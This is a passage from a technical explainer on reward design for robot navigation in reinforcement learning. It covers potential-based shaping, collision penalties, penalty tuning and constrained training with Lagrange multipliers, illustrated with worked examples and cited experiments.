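They also tried to make the agent more cautious by lowering the potential by 0.118 on cells next to lava. The area under the curve hardly changed, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The theory predicts this, because an agent that moves next to the lava loses the 0.118 but gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The opening, which is the only way through, is also in line with the lava, so its potential was lowered too.

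In simulation, these deaths only waste training time. For a robot learning on real hardware, a progress reward that doubled the early crash rate would be a serious problem, even if the finished policy were just as safe.

In their preprint, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two 9 × 9 tasks and one PPO configuration, which they did not tune separately for each reward. The shortest-path potential also gives the agent information about the map through the reward, and they did not test whether giving that information directly to the critic would help as much.

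### The same comparison on a drone

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result carries over to larger problems. The researchers used PPO to train quadrotors to fly between obstacles using a depth camera. Before training, they computed path distances by running Dijkstra's algorithm on a 3D grid map of each simulated scene. The reward was the old path distance minus the new one, clipped to a fixed range, so it was a plain progress reward rather than an exact potential difference. The drones did not have this map in flight.

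Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in eight unseen scenes, with 50 flights in each. To succeed, a flight had to finish within 5 metres of the goal. The table shows the success rates for the two distances used in the progress reward, before they added any safety mechanisms.

| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
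| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

The gap widens with speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the straight-line policy's failures to its short-sightedness in clutter. A fast drone that flies into a U-shaped pocket probably does not have time to turn round, though a slow one may.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs. In the grid experiment, training failed with some random seeds and worked well with others, so the 0% at 9 m/s could come from one unlucky run. But the shortest-path distance performed best at all four speeds, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall ranking. Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that the study does not separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the reward's form.

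### Shifting and scaling the potential

Scaling the potential or shifting it by a constant leaves the optimal policies alone, but both changes affect learning.

The effect of a constant is easiest to see with realistic step sizes. A robot driving at half a metre per second with ten commands a second moves 5 centimetres per step. With γ = 0.99, its shaping rewards are:

| Progress reward | Step forward | Stand still | Step back |
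|---|---|---|---|
| Φ = −distance, 10 m from the goal | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Φ = −distance, 1 m from the goal | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Φ = 10 − distance, 10 m from the goal | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Φ = 10 − distance, 1 m from the goal | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Plain progress, at any distance | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot more than about 5 metres away earns a positive reward for driving directly away from the goal. Adding 10 to the potential fixes this but makes the reward for approaching negative within the last 5 metres. A step forward always earns more than a step back, so a learner that has tried both can tell them apart. The sign matters when the learner has tried only one, because it then compares that step's reward with an initial estimate.

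Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has this defect for small enough steps. What they can fix is the average level. Their rule is to shift the potential so that every ordinary step gains an extra reward of

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the learner's initial estimate and r is the task's own reward for an ordinary step. A step that makes progress then tends to raise the estimate, and one that does not tends to lower it. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each one, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

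Shifting the potential has a drawback on the last step of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward on every ordinary step means lowering the potential by 100, which also adds 100 to the reward on the last step. Setting b = 1 gave the best results in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Each step there has a reward of −1, and an episode ends only when the car succeeds or time runs out. In Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode usually ends because the pole has fallen. Positive shifts reduced performance almost to zero there, probably because dropping the pole now gave the largest reward. A robot whose episodes end in a crash has the same problem.

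Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should also be scaled to stay between zero and the goal reward, assuming an initial estimate of zero and no other rewards along the way. If the potential is negative, ending the episode anywhere, including in lava, earns a bonus. If it exceeds the goal reward, the step into the goal has a negative total reward. For a success reward of 10, a potential of 10 − distance therefore stays in this range only within 10 metres of the goal.

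A shift did not fix one failure in the grid experiment, in which 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs on the wall task with the 5 × 5 view never learned. The other 7 finished with success rates of 94% to 100%. In almost every training episode of the failed runs, the agent went in circles until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still far from the goal was the cause, because the agent in these runs earned 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward when it timed out and only 2.11 to 2.14 when it succeeded.

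They therefore added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. But 2 of 10 new runs still never learned, whereas every run with the sparse reward had, and the trained policies looped about as often as before. The critic may be unable to estimate the potential from such a small view, or the software's rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation. They had also set out to test whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, and did not find that it does.

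*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) offers a simpler way around the sign problem. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a set height and moving its legs symmetrically. They gave these rewards either directly at each step or as potential differences, and ran each version ten times. The potential form sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to the reward weights and therefore easier to tune.

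However, the discount factor in the shaping formula made their training unstable, so they set it to 1 in that formula, which reduces it to plain progress. This gave up the strict guarantee, but training converged faster and more stably. The trade seems reasonable for a robot that takes small steps many times a second, and it may be another reason why navigation papers rarely include the discount factor.

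### Learning the potential from images

A designer without a usable distance can try to learn the potential instead. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko get this potential from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The training software shows the model two camera images and a short description of the task, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A separate network learns from these answers to score each image, and the software maps the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9. Success earns 1, so the potential stays within the limits derived in 2025. The scores continue to update during training as new answers arrive, and the invariance guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

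The experiments covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five runs for each. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card and picked the right image in only 48% to 75% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. Training was still faster than with the sparse reward alone. On the button-pressing task, where 59% of the answers were right, the learned potential beat a reward that human designers had written for the task. On two tasks where the answers were no better than guesses, the gain was slight.

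When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. They also tested replacing the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy, but the robot still learned to open a door when every answer was wrong. This is perhaps the best practical argument for using the exact potential form, since a bad potential slows learning without changing the task.

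None of this involved navigation, and every episode ran for a fixed number of steps, so a crash could not end one early. A model that compares two photographs of a robot in a building may well pick the one where the robot is nearer the goal in a straight line, which would bring back the original problem with walls.

### Doing without a map

Trott and colleagues kept the straight-line distance and changed how the agent learns from it. In their method, Sibling Rivalry, the agent makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal. An attempt that succeeds scores 1. Otherwise, its score is the distance from where it ended to where the other attempt ended, minus the distance from where it ended to the goal, capped at zero. Two attempts that end in the same dead end get no credit for being far apart, so the agent has a reason to try elsewhere. The method also usually leaves the attempt that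 ended closer to the goal out of the update unless it reached the goal, because that attempt shows where the agent is likely to get stuck.

The agent found the goal in all five runs in the maze where ordinary PPO had failed. But in U-shaped mazes with very long arms, its success depended on carefully tuning the threshold for including the closer attempt. Using the map is probably better when the designer has one.

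Even the shortest-path distance is a poor measure of progress for some vehicles. To move one metre to its left, a car has to drive away and come back, even when nothing is in the way. A progress reward would penalize the first half of this manoeuvre, so Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025) did not use one in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*. They trained a 100-kilogram rover that steers with both its front and rear wheels and cannot turn on the spot. The rover gets −1 at each step until it comes within 15 centimetres of the goal, where it gets +1.

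To make this learnable, they used *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels the goals of stored attempts. If the rover was meant to reach point A but ended up at point B, the software stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal, so that it counts as a success and provides an example of how to reach B. After enough attempts, the policy network can generalise from the places the rover has reached to the ones it has not. The method requires an algorithm that learns from stored steps, such as SAC, and a policy that receives the goal as an input.

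The rover reached 97% of its goals, and 95% of a new set, compared with 29% and 24% for an earlier framework. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to relabelling, because the earlier framework differed in more than its reward. The tests were also in simulation, with one stationary obstacle.

Relabelling helped much less in Trott and colleagues' maze, where the agent found the goal in only one of five runs. Its attempts ended in the near part of the maze, and learning to reach those places did not teach it how to reach the far end. The rover's goals were all within about three metres of its start, close to where its failed attempts would have ended. Relabelling therefore looks better suited to short, awkward manoeuvres than to long routes.

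It also replaces only the progress reward, so Deflesselle and colleagues still had to give the rover −10 for coming within 5 centimetres of the obstacle and −100 for leaving its workspace.

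## What goes wrong when safety is a penalty inside the reward?

A collision penalty has to be high enough to keep a trained robot out of dangerous shortcuts, but low enough that an untrained robot keeps moving. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note that low penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. They add that the only way to judge each candidate reward is to train a policy with it.

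### A narrow gap

Suppose the goal is 10 metres away, and the robot earns 1 per metre of progress and 10 for arriving, with no discounting. It can take a safe route or a narrow gap that reduces its time penalty by 1. It crashes in the gap 5% of the time, after 6 metres of progress, and a crash ends the episode.

A crash lowers the robot's total reward by 14 + C: the 4 it would have earned for the remaining metres, the 10 for arriving, and the collision penalty C. With a 5% chance of a crash, taking the gap has an expected loss of 0.05 × (14 + C) and a gain of 1, so it raises the expected reward whenever C is below 6.

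Now take an untrained policy that arrives 10% of the time and otherwise crashes, also after 6 metres. Its average return is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (6 − C), or 7.4 − 0.9C. A robot that stands still gets 0, so standing still is better once C exceeds about 8.2. (This leaves out any time cost for standing still, which would raise the second limit.)

The usable range runs from 6 to 8.2, and small changes to the example move it or close it:

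| Change to the example | Gap is worth taking below | Standing still beats the untrained policy above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.2 |
| The gap causes a crash 4% of the time | 11 | 8.2 |
| The gap saves 1.5 units of time cost | 16 | 8.2 |
| The untrained robot crashes after 1 metre | 6 | 3.2 |
| Progress earns 2 per metre | 2 | 15.3 |
| There is no progress reward | 10 | 1.1 |

In four of the six rows, no charge satisfies both conditions. The safer gap in the second row needs a higher charge because a smaller risk has a smaller expected charge, so the robot accepts it more readily. If the robot's owner tolerates one crash in 100 trips, the charge has to be 86 to keep the robot out of every riskier gap that saves 1 unit. On a map where a gap saves 2 units, the same charge lets the robot accept a risk of up to 2%. A single charge therefore allows different crash rates on different maps.

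The last two rows show an advantage of plain progress. An untrained robot keeps the progress reward it earned before a crash, which raises the upper limit, and a trained robot loses more by crashing because it misses the rest of that reward. Exact potential-based shaping has neither effect, so its limits are the same as with no progress reward.

A penalty above the upper limit does not always make training fail, because that limit depends on how the policy learns, whereas the lower limit depends only on which policy is best. PPO and SAC adjust single actions rather than choosing between whole behaviours, and a robot may learn to steer before it learns to stop. Wang and colleagues set the collision penalty at 10, equal to the reward for success, and their conventionally trained policy still reached 93% of its goals in the training environment.

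### Searching for the right penalties

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when a reward has several such penalties. Part of the team was working at the video-game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Their agent has to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements:

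- look at a marker 90% of the time;
- stay off the lava 99% of the time;
- avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

The reward at each step is a small progress term plus a success term, minus a fixed penalty for each requirement the agent is breaking. Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

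| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Those with penalties from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

All seven agents in the first search met the marker requirement, because looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal. Avoiding lava interferes much more. The two successful pairs were a marker penalty of 0.10 with a lava penalty of 2.0, and 0.25 with 1.0. A designer who had first settled on a marker penalty of 2, which worked well alone, would have found no lava penalty in the search grid that worked with it, and would have had to choose the marker penalty again.

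The zero in the last row doesn't prove that no suitable penalties exist. Seven values over a hundredfold range make a coarse grid, and with only one agent trained per combination, some good settings may have failed through bad luck. Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search method would help somewhat. But the last search alone took about a billion training steps, and a designer who changes the task may have to repeat it.

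Calculating the penalties in advance does not solve the problem either. Roy and colleagues point out that current algorithms do not reliably find the best policy, so a reward can describe the right behaviour and still produce the wrong one. The designer needs penalties that lead a particular algorithm to an acceptable policy, which is harder than finding penalties under which the best policy is acceptable. Roy and colleagues use these results to argue for constraints instead of penalties.

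### Rewards with a dozen terms

Many designers have responded by adding terms. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, built a robot that follows written instructions using a large pre-trained model. A separate small policy, trained with PPO, drives the robot around obstacles. They mention 14 reward terms in the main text and list 12 in the supplement:

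| Term | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | 100 × the increase in e^(−distance/4) |
| Arrival within 0.5 m | +20 |
| Time | −0.05 |
| Speed towards the goal | up to 1.5 |
| Facing the goal while moving | up to 1 |
| Turning towards the goal | 2 × the reduction in heading error |
| Moving at all | up to 0.2 |
| Collision | −30 |
| Obstacle close ahead | down to −3 |
| Turning in open space | −0.3 × the turning rate |
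| Steering towards the wider side | 2.5 × the difference between the sides × the turning rate |
| Stalling for more than a second | down to −2 |

These formulas contain more than 20 hand-chosen numbers, including the distances at which terms switch on and off. A search like Roy and colleagues' over the 12 main weights would take 7¹² runs (almost 14 billion), so designers have to rely on judgement and a few trials.

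The robot can offset the collision penalty of 30 with less than 0.8 seconds of driving, even though the penalty looks large beside the other reward terms. The robot acts 15 times a second. At its top speed of half a metre per second, facing the goal with more than 3.13 metres clear ahead, it receives about 2.6 per step before any progress reward, so it makes up the penalty in fewer than 12 steps.

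The reward terms also interact. When the nearest obstacle ahead comes within 0.8 metres, the rewards for speed and for facing the goal switch off. By the printed formulas, the reward for a robot driving at full speed in otherwise open space then drops from roughly 0 to −1.55 per step, because the robot loses the 1.6 in rewards that offset the penalty for the obstacle ahead. Changing that penalty would also change how attractive it is to approach an obstacle.

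The policy reached its goal in 87.3% of 2,048 simulated trips, compared with 57.4% for the best of four classical planners. It collided in 10.6% of trips, and the rate rose from 5.1% when the goal was 5 metres away to 14.5% at 20 metres. One classical planner collided less often, in 7.8% of trips, but got stuck in about a third. These collision rates exclude contacts with a force of 200 newtons or less. Jeong and colleagues do not report results with other reward weights, so a better setting may exist.

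*From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reward with many terms. It trains a navigation foundation model, a large network meant to steer many kinds of robot, on about 100 hours of recorded trips, then improves it with PPO in simulated streets. The reward adds 2,000 for arrival and subtracts 200 for a collision and 10 for leaving the walkable area. Other terms reward being near the goal and moving towards it, and apply small penalties for sharp turns, closeness to obstacles and departures from a reference path. The smallest weight is 0.00005, one forty-millionth of the reward for arrival.

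The penalty for closeness to obstacles is weighted so low that it can hardly matter. It subtracts at most 0.02 from the reward per step, so a robot could stay right beside an obstacle for 10,000 steps before the total matched the penalty for one collision.

Reinforcement learning with this reward still reduced collisions. In the simulated benchmark with static obstacles, the average number per trip fell from 0.87 to 0.69. In tests on real robots, it fell from 0.78 to 0.60 for a wheeled robot and from 0.91 to 0.62 for a four-legged one. These rates are still high, at more than one collision every two trips, but the reward isn't necessarily to blame. The model sees only camera images, and He and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to its lack of 3D perception.

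### When a penalty should change the best policy

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so it cannot help if the optimal policy passes too close to obstacles. A collision penalty is zero whether the agent misses a wall by a millimetre or by a metre. If each step also carries a small penalty, the optimal policy takes the shortest path that avoids contact, however narrowly.

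*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) used a penalty to correct this. The robot is a simulated arm whose hand has to reach goals behind two pillars. The policy receives the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars. The pillars drift by up to 1.5 centimetres but otherwise stay in the same place, so the policy can learn to go around them from the reward alone. Their radius is 3 centimetres during training and up to 5.5 centimetres in the tests.

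Hao adds a repulsive cost that begins 8 centimetres from a pillar's surface:

cost per step = 1.5 × ((8 − clearance in cm) / 8)²

This comes to 0.02 at 7 centimetres, 0.375 at 4 centimetres and 1.5 at contact. By comparison, each step costs 0.05, and each step inside a pillar costs a further 0.2. (The pillars are not solid in the simulation, so the hand can pass through them.)

The name *potential field* is misleading here because the cost depends on the hand's position, not on the difference between two potentials. The invariance theorem therefore does not apply, and the cost can change the best path, as Hao intends. If the same formula were used as a potential, the best path would stay the same, as it did when Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential beside the lava.

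A larger collision penalty is the obvious alternative, so Hao tested penalties 25 and 50 times the original. In the table, success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Average clearance in training conditions | Success, 3 cm pillars | Success, 4 cm pillars | Success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision charge of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision charge of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
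| Collision charge of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Charge of 0.2 plus repulsive cost | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The clearances are averages of each trip's closest approach. All 30 training runs with the repulsive cost produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars, compared with only 2 of 10 runs with a collision penalty of 10. The typical run also stopped colliding earlier with the repulsive cost, by 15,000 steps rather than about 127,500.

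The extra clearance lengthens the path by about 19%. The policy cannot observe how wide the pillars are, so it follows the same path whatever their size, and the margin shrinks to 22.9 millimetres at the largest radius. Better sensing alone would not have helped. When Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions and distances but left out the repulsive cost, it still collided in 83.1% of trips around the widest pillars, probably because the reward gave it too little incentive to go around them.

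This penalty also needs a suitable weight. When Hao doubled the weight from 1.5 to 3, the policy failed to learn to reach the goal in 3 of 10 runs, as it did when the collision penalty was too large. Even at the original weight, 2 of 20 runs failed this way with SAC, and 2 of 20 with TD3, a related algorithm.

The comparison probably makes the repulsive cost look somewhat better than it is. The collision penalty is only 0.2 per step, so a policy loses little reward by driving the hand through a pillar, which explains part of the collapse when the repulsive cost is removed. Hao did not test penalties above 10 or compare against constrained training. Hao notes that a limit on collisions would not by itself keep the robot at a distance, because a policy that barely misses every obstacle also meets the limit. The designer would have to count closeness as a cost.

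A penalty is a reasonable way to balance clearance against path length. More clearance is usually better and a longer path is usually worse, but no one requires an exact clearance, so a designer can adjust one weight until the paths look right. A penalty works less well for collisions, because someone usually has a maximum acceptable level in mind.

### What ending the episode adds to the charge

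In the gap example, a crash lowered the robot's total reward by 14 + C, of which 14 came from ending the episode. This hidden penalty depends on the reward the robot would have earned afterwards. For a competent robot, it is 20 at the start of the route and 11 after 9 metres, so the same collision penalty C deters the robot less as it approaches the goal.

A crash also forfeits the reward the robot would have earned afterwards, and this loss can be much larger than the explicit collision penalty. Under the reward of He and colleagues, a robot about to arrive loses 2,200 by crashing: 200 from the collision penalty and 2,000 in forfeited reward. Doubling the penalty would raise the total loss by only 9%. Jeong and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.96, so an uninterrupted drive earning 2.6 per step has a discounted return of about 65, more than twice their collision penalty of 30.

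An untrained robot has less future reward to lose in a collision, so the hidden penalty starts small, when collisions are most frequent, and grows as the policy improves. If a designer tunes the explicit collision penalty by watching early training, the total penalty will be larger for the finished policy than it was during tuning.

If the remaining rewards are negative, ending the episode becomes a hidden bonus. This seems to have happened in Hao's first attempts, where a collision ended the episode and, without the repulsive penalty, the policy collapsed to colliding in 100% of training episodes. At every step, the reward subtracts the distance to the goal in metres and a step penalty of 0.05, so a hand 40 centimetres from its goal loses about 0.45 per step. If the collision penalty was 0.2, as in the main experiments, avoiding even one more step would have outweighed it. Hao then let episodes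 continue after a collision, which removed the incentive to crash but also the hidden penalty for ending an episode early.

For the same reason, a penalty for bad behaviour is not interchangeable with a bonus for good behaviour. Roy and colleagues note that bonuses can lead an agent to prolong the episode to collect more of them, while penalties can lead it to end the episode as soon as possible. A robot rewarded for each safe step, instead of penalized for each unsafe one, may therefore delay reaching its goal.

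Whatever the size of the penalty, ending the episode at a collision also gives the robot less practice in the places where it crashes, because the simulator moves it to a new starting point. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by using a *collision budget*, the number of collisions allowed before a reset. Until the robot has used up its budget, it stays where it is, with the same obstacles and goal, and has to find its own way out.

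Their learning algorithm, SAC, still stores every collision with a reward of −10 and counts no reward after it, so the hidden penalty remains. If the robot gets free on the next step, the software does not store that step. Otherwise the policy would learn to value a situation that cannot occur in a real trip, where the first collision counts as failure. If the next step is another collision, the software stores it as another example of what to avoid.

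With a budget of two, success in the training environment rose from 93% to 96%. The policy also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps. These are averages over ten runs, and the reward, the network and the amount of training were the same in both conditions. A designer who saw only the weaker policy might well have started adjusting the collision penalty, although the reward was not what limited its performance.

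Wang and colleagues tried discarding any collision in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees, to keep near-identical crashes out of the stored experience under large budgets. With a budget of 50, this removed 94% of the stored collisions. Across budgets from 2 to 50, the gap between the best and worst success rates on the unseen layout shrank from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

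The paper also tests the budget-of-two policy on three real robots in four cluttered rooms. The policy reached its goals in all four, while the conventionally trained policy got stuck or collided in each. The paper does not report the number of attempts, so these trials show that the policy can work on real hardware, but not how often it does.

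## How does a constraint do the work of a penalty weight?

With a fixed collision penalty, the crash rate depends on the map, the other rewards and the learning algorithm. In constrained training, the designer fixes the acceptable crash rate and the training software works out the penalty.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs and a limit on each. The usual reference is Altman's 1999 book, though Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, cite work on the same problem from as early as 1983. With a single cost, the problem is:

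maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*.

### From a limit to a price

The formula keeps reward and cost apart, but algorithms such as PPO and SAC maximise a single number, so the software has to combine the two after all. It does this with the *Lagrangian*:

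L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

We can treat the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

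For any fixed λ, the part λd is the same for every policy. The best policy at that λ is the one that maximises the expected sum of

reward − λ × cost

This is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, so the learning algorithm still works with a penalty. But the designer no longer chooses its size. In the version that Roy and colleagues use, training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
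2. Measure the average cost in the batch.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.
4. Improve the policy with PPO, SAC or a similar algorithm, using reward − λ × cost as the reward.

The third step raises the penalty weight λ while the policy's cost J_C(π) exceeds the limit d, and lowers λ while the cost is below d. This is gradient descent on L with respect to λ, where the gradient is d − J_C(π).

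If a policy takes a long time to meet a limit, the multiplier λ keeps rising, and Roy and colleagues warn that very large multipliers destabilise learning. They rescale the weights of the reward and all the costs to add up to one, while Zhang, Vuong and Ross cap the multiplier.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found another problem in GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each attempt with others from the same start. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If it combines the reward and costs before dividing, the divisor depends on every multiplier, so raising the multiplier on one cost also changes how strongly the reward and the other costs affect the update. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each signal before combining them.

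### The narrow gap under a limit

In the narrow-gap example, the robot could take a safe detour or a gap in which it crashes 5% of the time. We now remove the collision penalty, count each crash as a cost of 1, and set the cost limit at 0.02, or two crashes per hundred trips. The detour's total reward is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19.0, with the 1 subtracted for extra time. The gap's total reward is 20 if the robot arrives and 6 if it crashes, which averages 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 6 = 19.3.

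Without a limit, the robot should always take the gap. With the limit, it can take the gap in 40% of trips, because 40% of 5% is 2%. Its average return is then 19.12, the highest of any feasible policy.

The same numbers give the penalty weight that the constraint implies. Each trip through the gap earns 0.3 more reward than the detour and causes 0.05 more crashes on average, so the two routes are equally good when the penalty per crash is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. This is also the penalty at which the gap stopped being worthwhile in the penalty version.

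The table shows how the training loop finds this penalty weight, starting from zero with a step size of 70. The table assumes that each batch is large enough to measure the crash rate exactly and that the policy adapts fully to each new weight.

| Batch | Price λ | Better route | Crash rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Gap | 5% | +2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | Gap | 5% | +2.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | Gap | 5% | +2.1 |
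| 4 | 6.3 | Detour | 0% | −1.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | Gap | 5% | +2.1 |
| 6 | 7.0 | Detour | 0% | −1.4 |
| 7 | 5.6 | Gap | 5% | +2.1 |
| 8 | 7.7 | Detour | 0% | −1.4 |

Batch 9 starts at 6.3 again, so batches 4 to 8 repeat from then on. The robot takes the gap in two of every five batches, and its average crash rate is exactly 2%.

The advantage over a fixed charge appears when the task changes. Under the same limit of 2%, some of the earlier variations on the example give:

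| Change to the example | Price λ | Trips through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 40% |
| The gap causes a crash 4% of the time | 11 | 50% |
| The gap saves 1.5 units of time cost | 16 | 40% |
| Progress earns 2 per metre | 2 | 40% |
| There is no progress reward | 10 | 40% |

The right price varies by a factor of eight, but the designer's limit stays the same, and so does the crash rate.

### A random choice at the fork

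A robot without memory can take the gap in 40% of its trips only by choosing at random each time it reaches the fork. Ordinary reinforcement learning never requires random choices, since some optimal policy always picks one fixed action in each state.

No fixed penalty makes taking the gap in 40% of trips the only optimal policy. The robot should always take the gap if the penalty is below 6 and always take the detour if it is above 6. At exactly 6, both routes are worth the same, so any mixture is optimal, including taking the gap every time and crashing in 5% of trips. A stricter limit of 1% would halve the share of trips through the gap to 20%, but the penalty weight would still be 6.

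Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, a robot needs a policy that is still best after λ adjusts to it.

The training loop may therefore never settle on a policy. In the table, the average over batches is right, but the policy in each batch either breaks the limit or gives up the gap. Szepesvári simulated the loop with one state and two actions, where the right answer was to take each action half the time. When the policy adapted faster than the multiplier, as in the table, it kept swinging between the two actions. When the multiplier adapted faster, the policy converged, but slowly and with oscillations. He adds that in nearly all papers that use two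 speeds, the policy adapts faster.

A designer who saves the last policy from a training run has to test it separately, because the training curve may show an average crash rate of 2% while the saved policy crashes in 5% of trips. PPO and SAC change a policy gradually and keep some randomness in its actions, which probably makes the swings smaller but doesn't guarantee the right mixture.

Some owners will not want a robot that chooses its route at random. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make a decision reproducible, but the owner would still have to explain why the robot was on the riskier route when it crashed. Without random choices, the robot in the example must always take the detour, which gives up only 0.12 of return. In other problems the loss can be as large as the difference between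 the best and the worst policy. Even deciding whether any fixed policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

### The robot uses up its allowance

Whenever accepting more crashes would increase the return, the optimal policy crashes exactly as often as the limit allows. Raising the limit from 2% to 3% would increase the share of trips through the gap from 40% to 60% and the return by 0.06. At 5%, the robot would take the gap every time, and the penalty weight implied by the constraint would fall to zero. A designer who adds a generous margin to the limit should therefore expect the robot to use it.

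The limit also applies to an average over all training episodes, so the robot can exceed it on some maps if it crashes less on others. Suppose half the training maps have no gap and no other danger. The robot can then take the gap in 80% of trips on the remaining maps, where its crash rate is 4%. The overall rate is still 2%, but the owner of a building with a gap gets a robot that crashes twice as often as that.

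Szepesvári gives a simpler case with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but uses 1 unit of allowance, while each episode that starts on the right adds 1 unit. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move. If three-quarters start there, it may move in a third of those, and if half do, it may always move. The best action in the left state thus depends on how often other episodes start on the right, which cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process. A robot that meets its limit in training can therefore exceed it in a building with a different mix of routes. Setting a separate limit for each kind of map would prevent some of this, but each limit would need its own multiplier.

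### Writing a cost

Roy and colleagues recommend *indicator costs*, which are 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted sum of such a cost is the frequency of the event multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, so dividing the limit by that series turns it into a frequency. To allow the agent to be in lava for at most 1% of its steps, the designer sets the limit to 0.01. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over all steps in a batch.

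A crash rate per step is different from a crash rate per trip. If trips last 200 steps and a crash ends the trip, crashing on 2% of trips means crashing on 0.01% of steps. A robot could halve its crash rate per step by taking twice as long over every trip, without becoming any safer.

Discounting can distort a limit as well. If the software discounts costs with γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a crash. A limit of 0.02 on the discounted cost would then allow the robot to crash in 5.5% of trips if each crash happened at step 100. The designer should use the undiscounted count to limit crashes per trip.

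Crashes are also so rare that their rate is hard to measure. A robot that always takes the gap crashes on 5% of trips, but in about 12% of batches of 100 trips it will crash at most twice, and λ will then stay the same or fall. A robot that exactly meets the limit will have no crashes in about 13% of batches.

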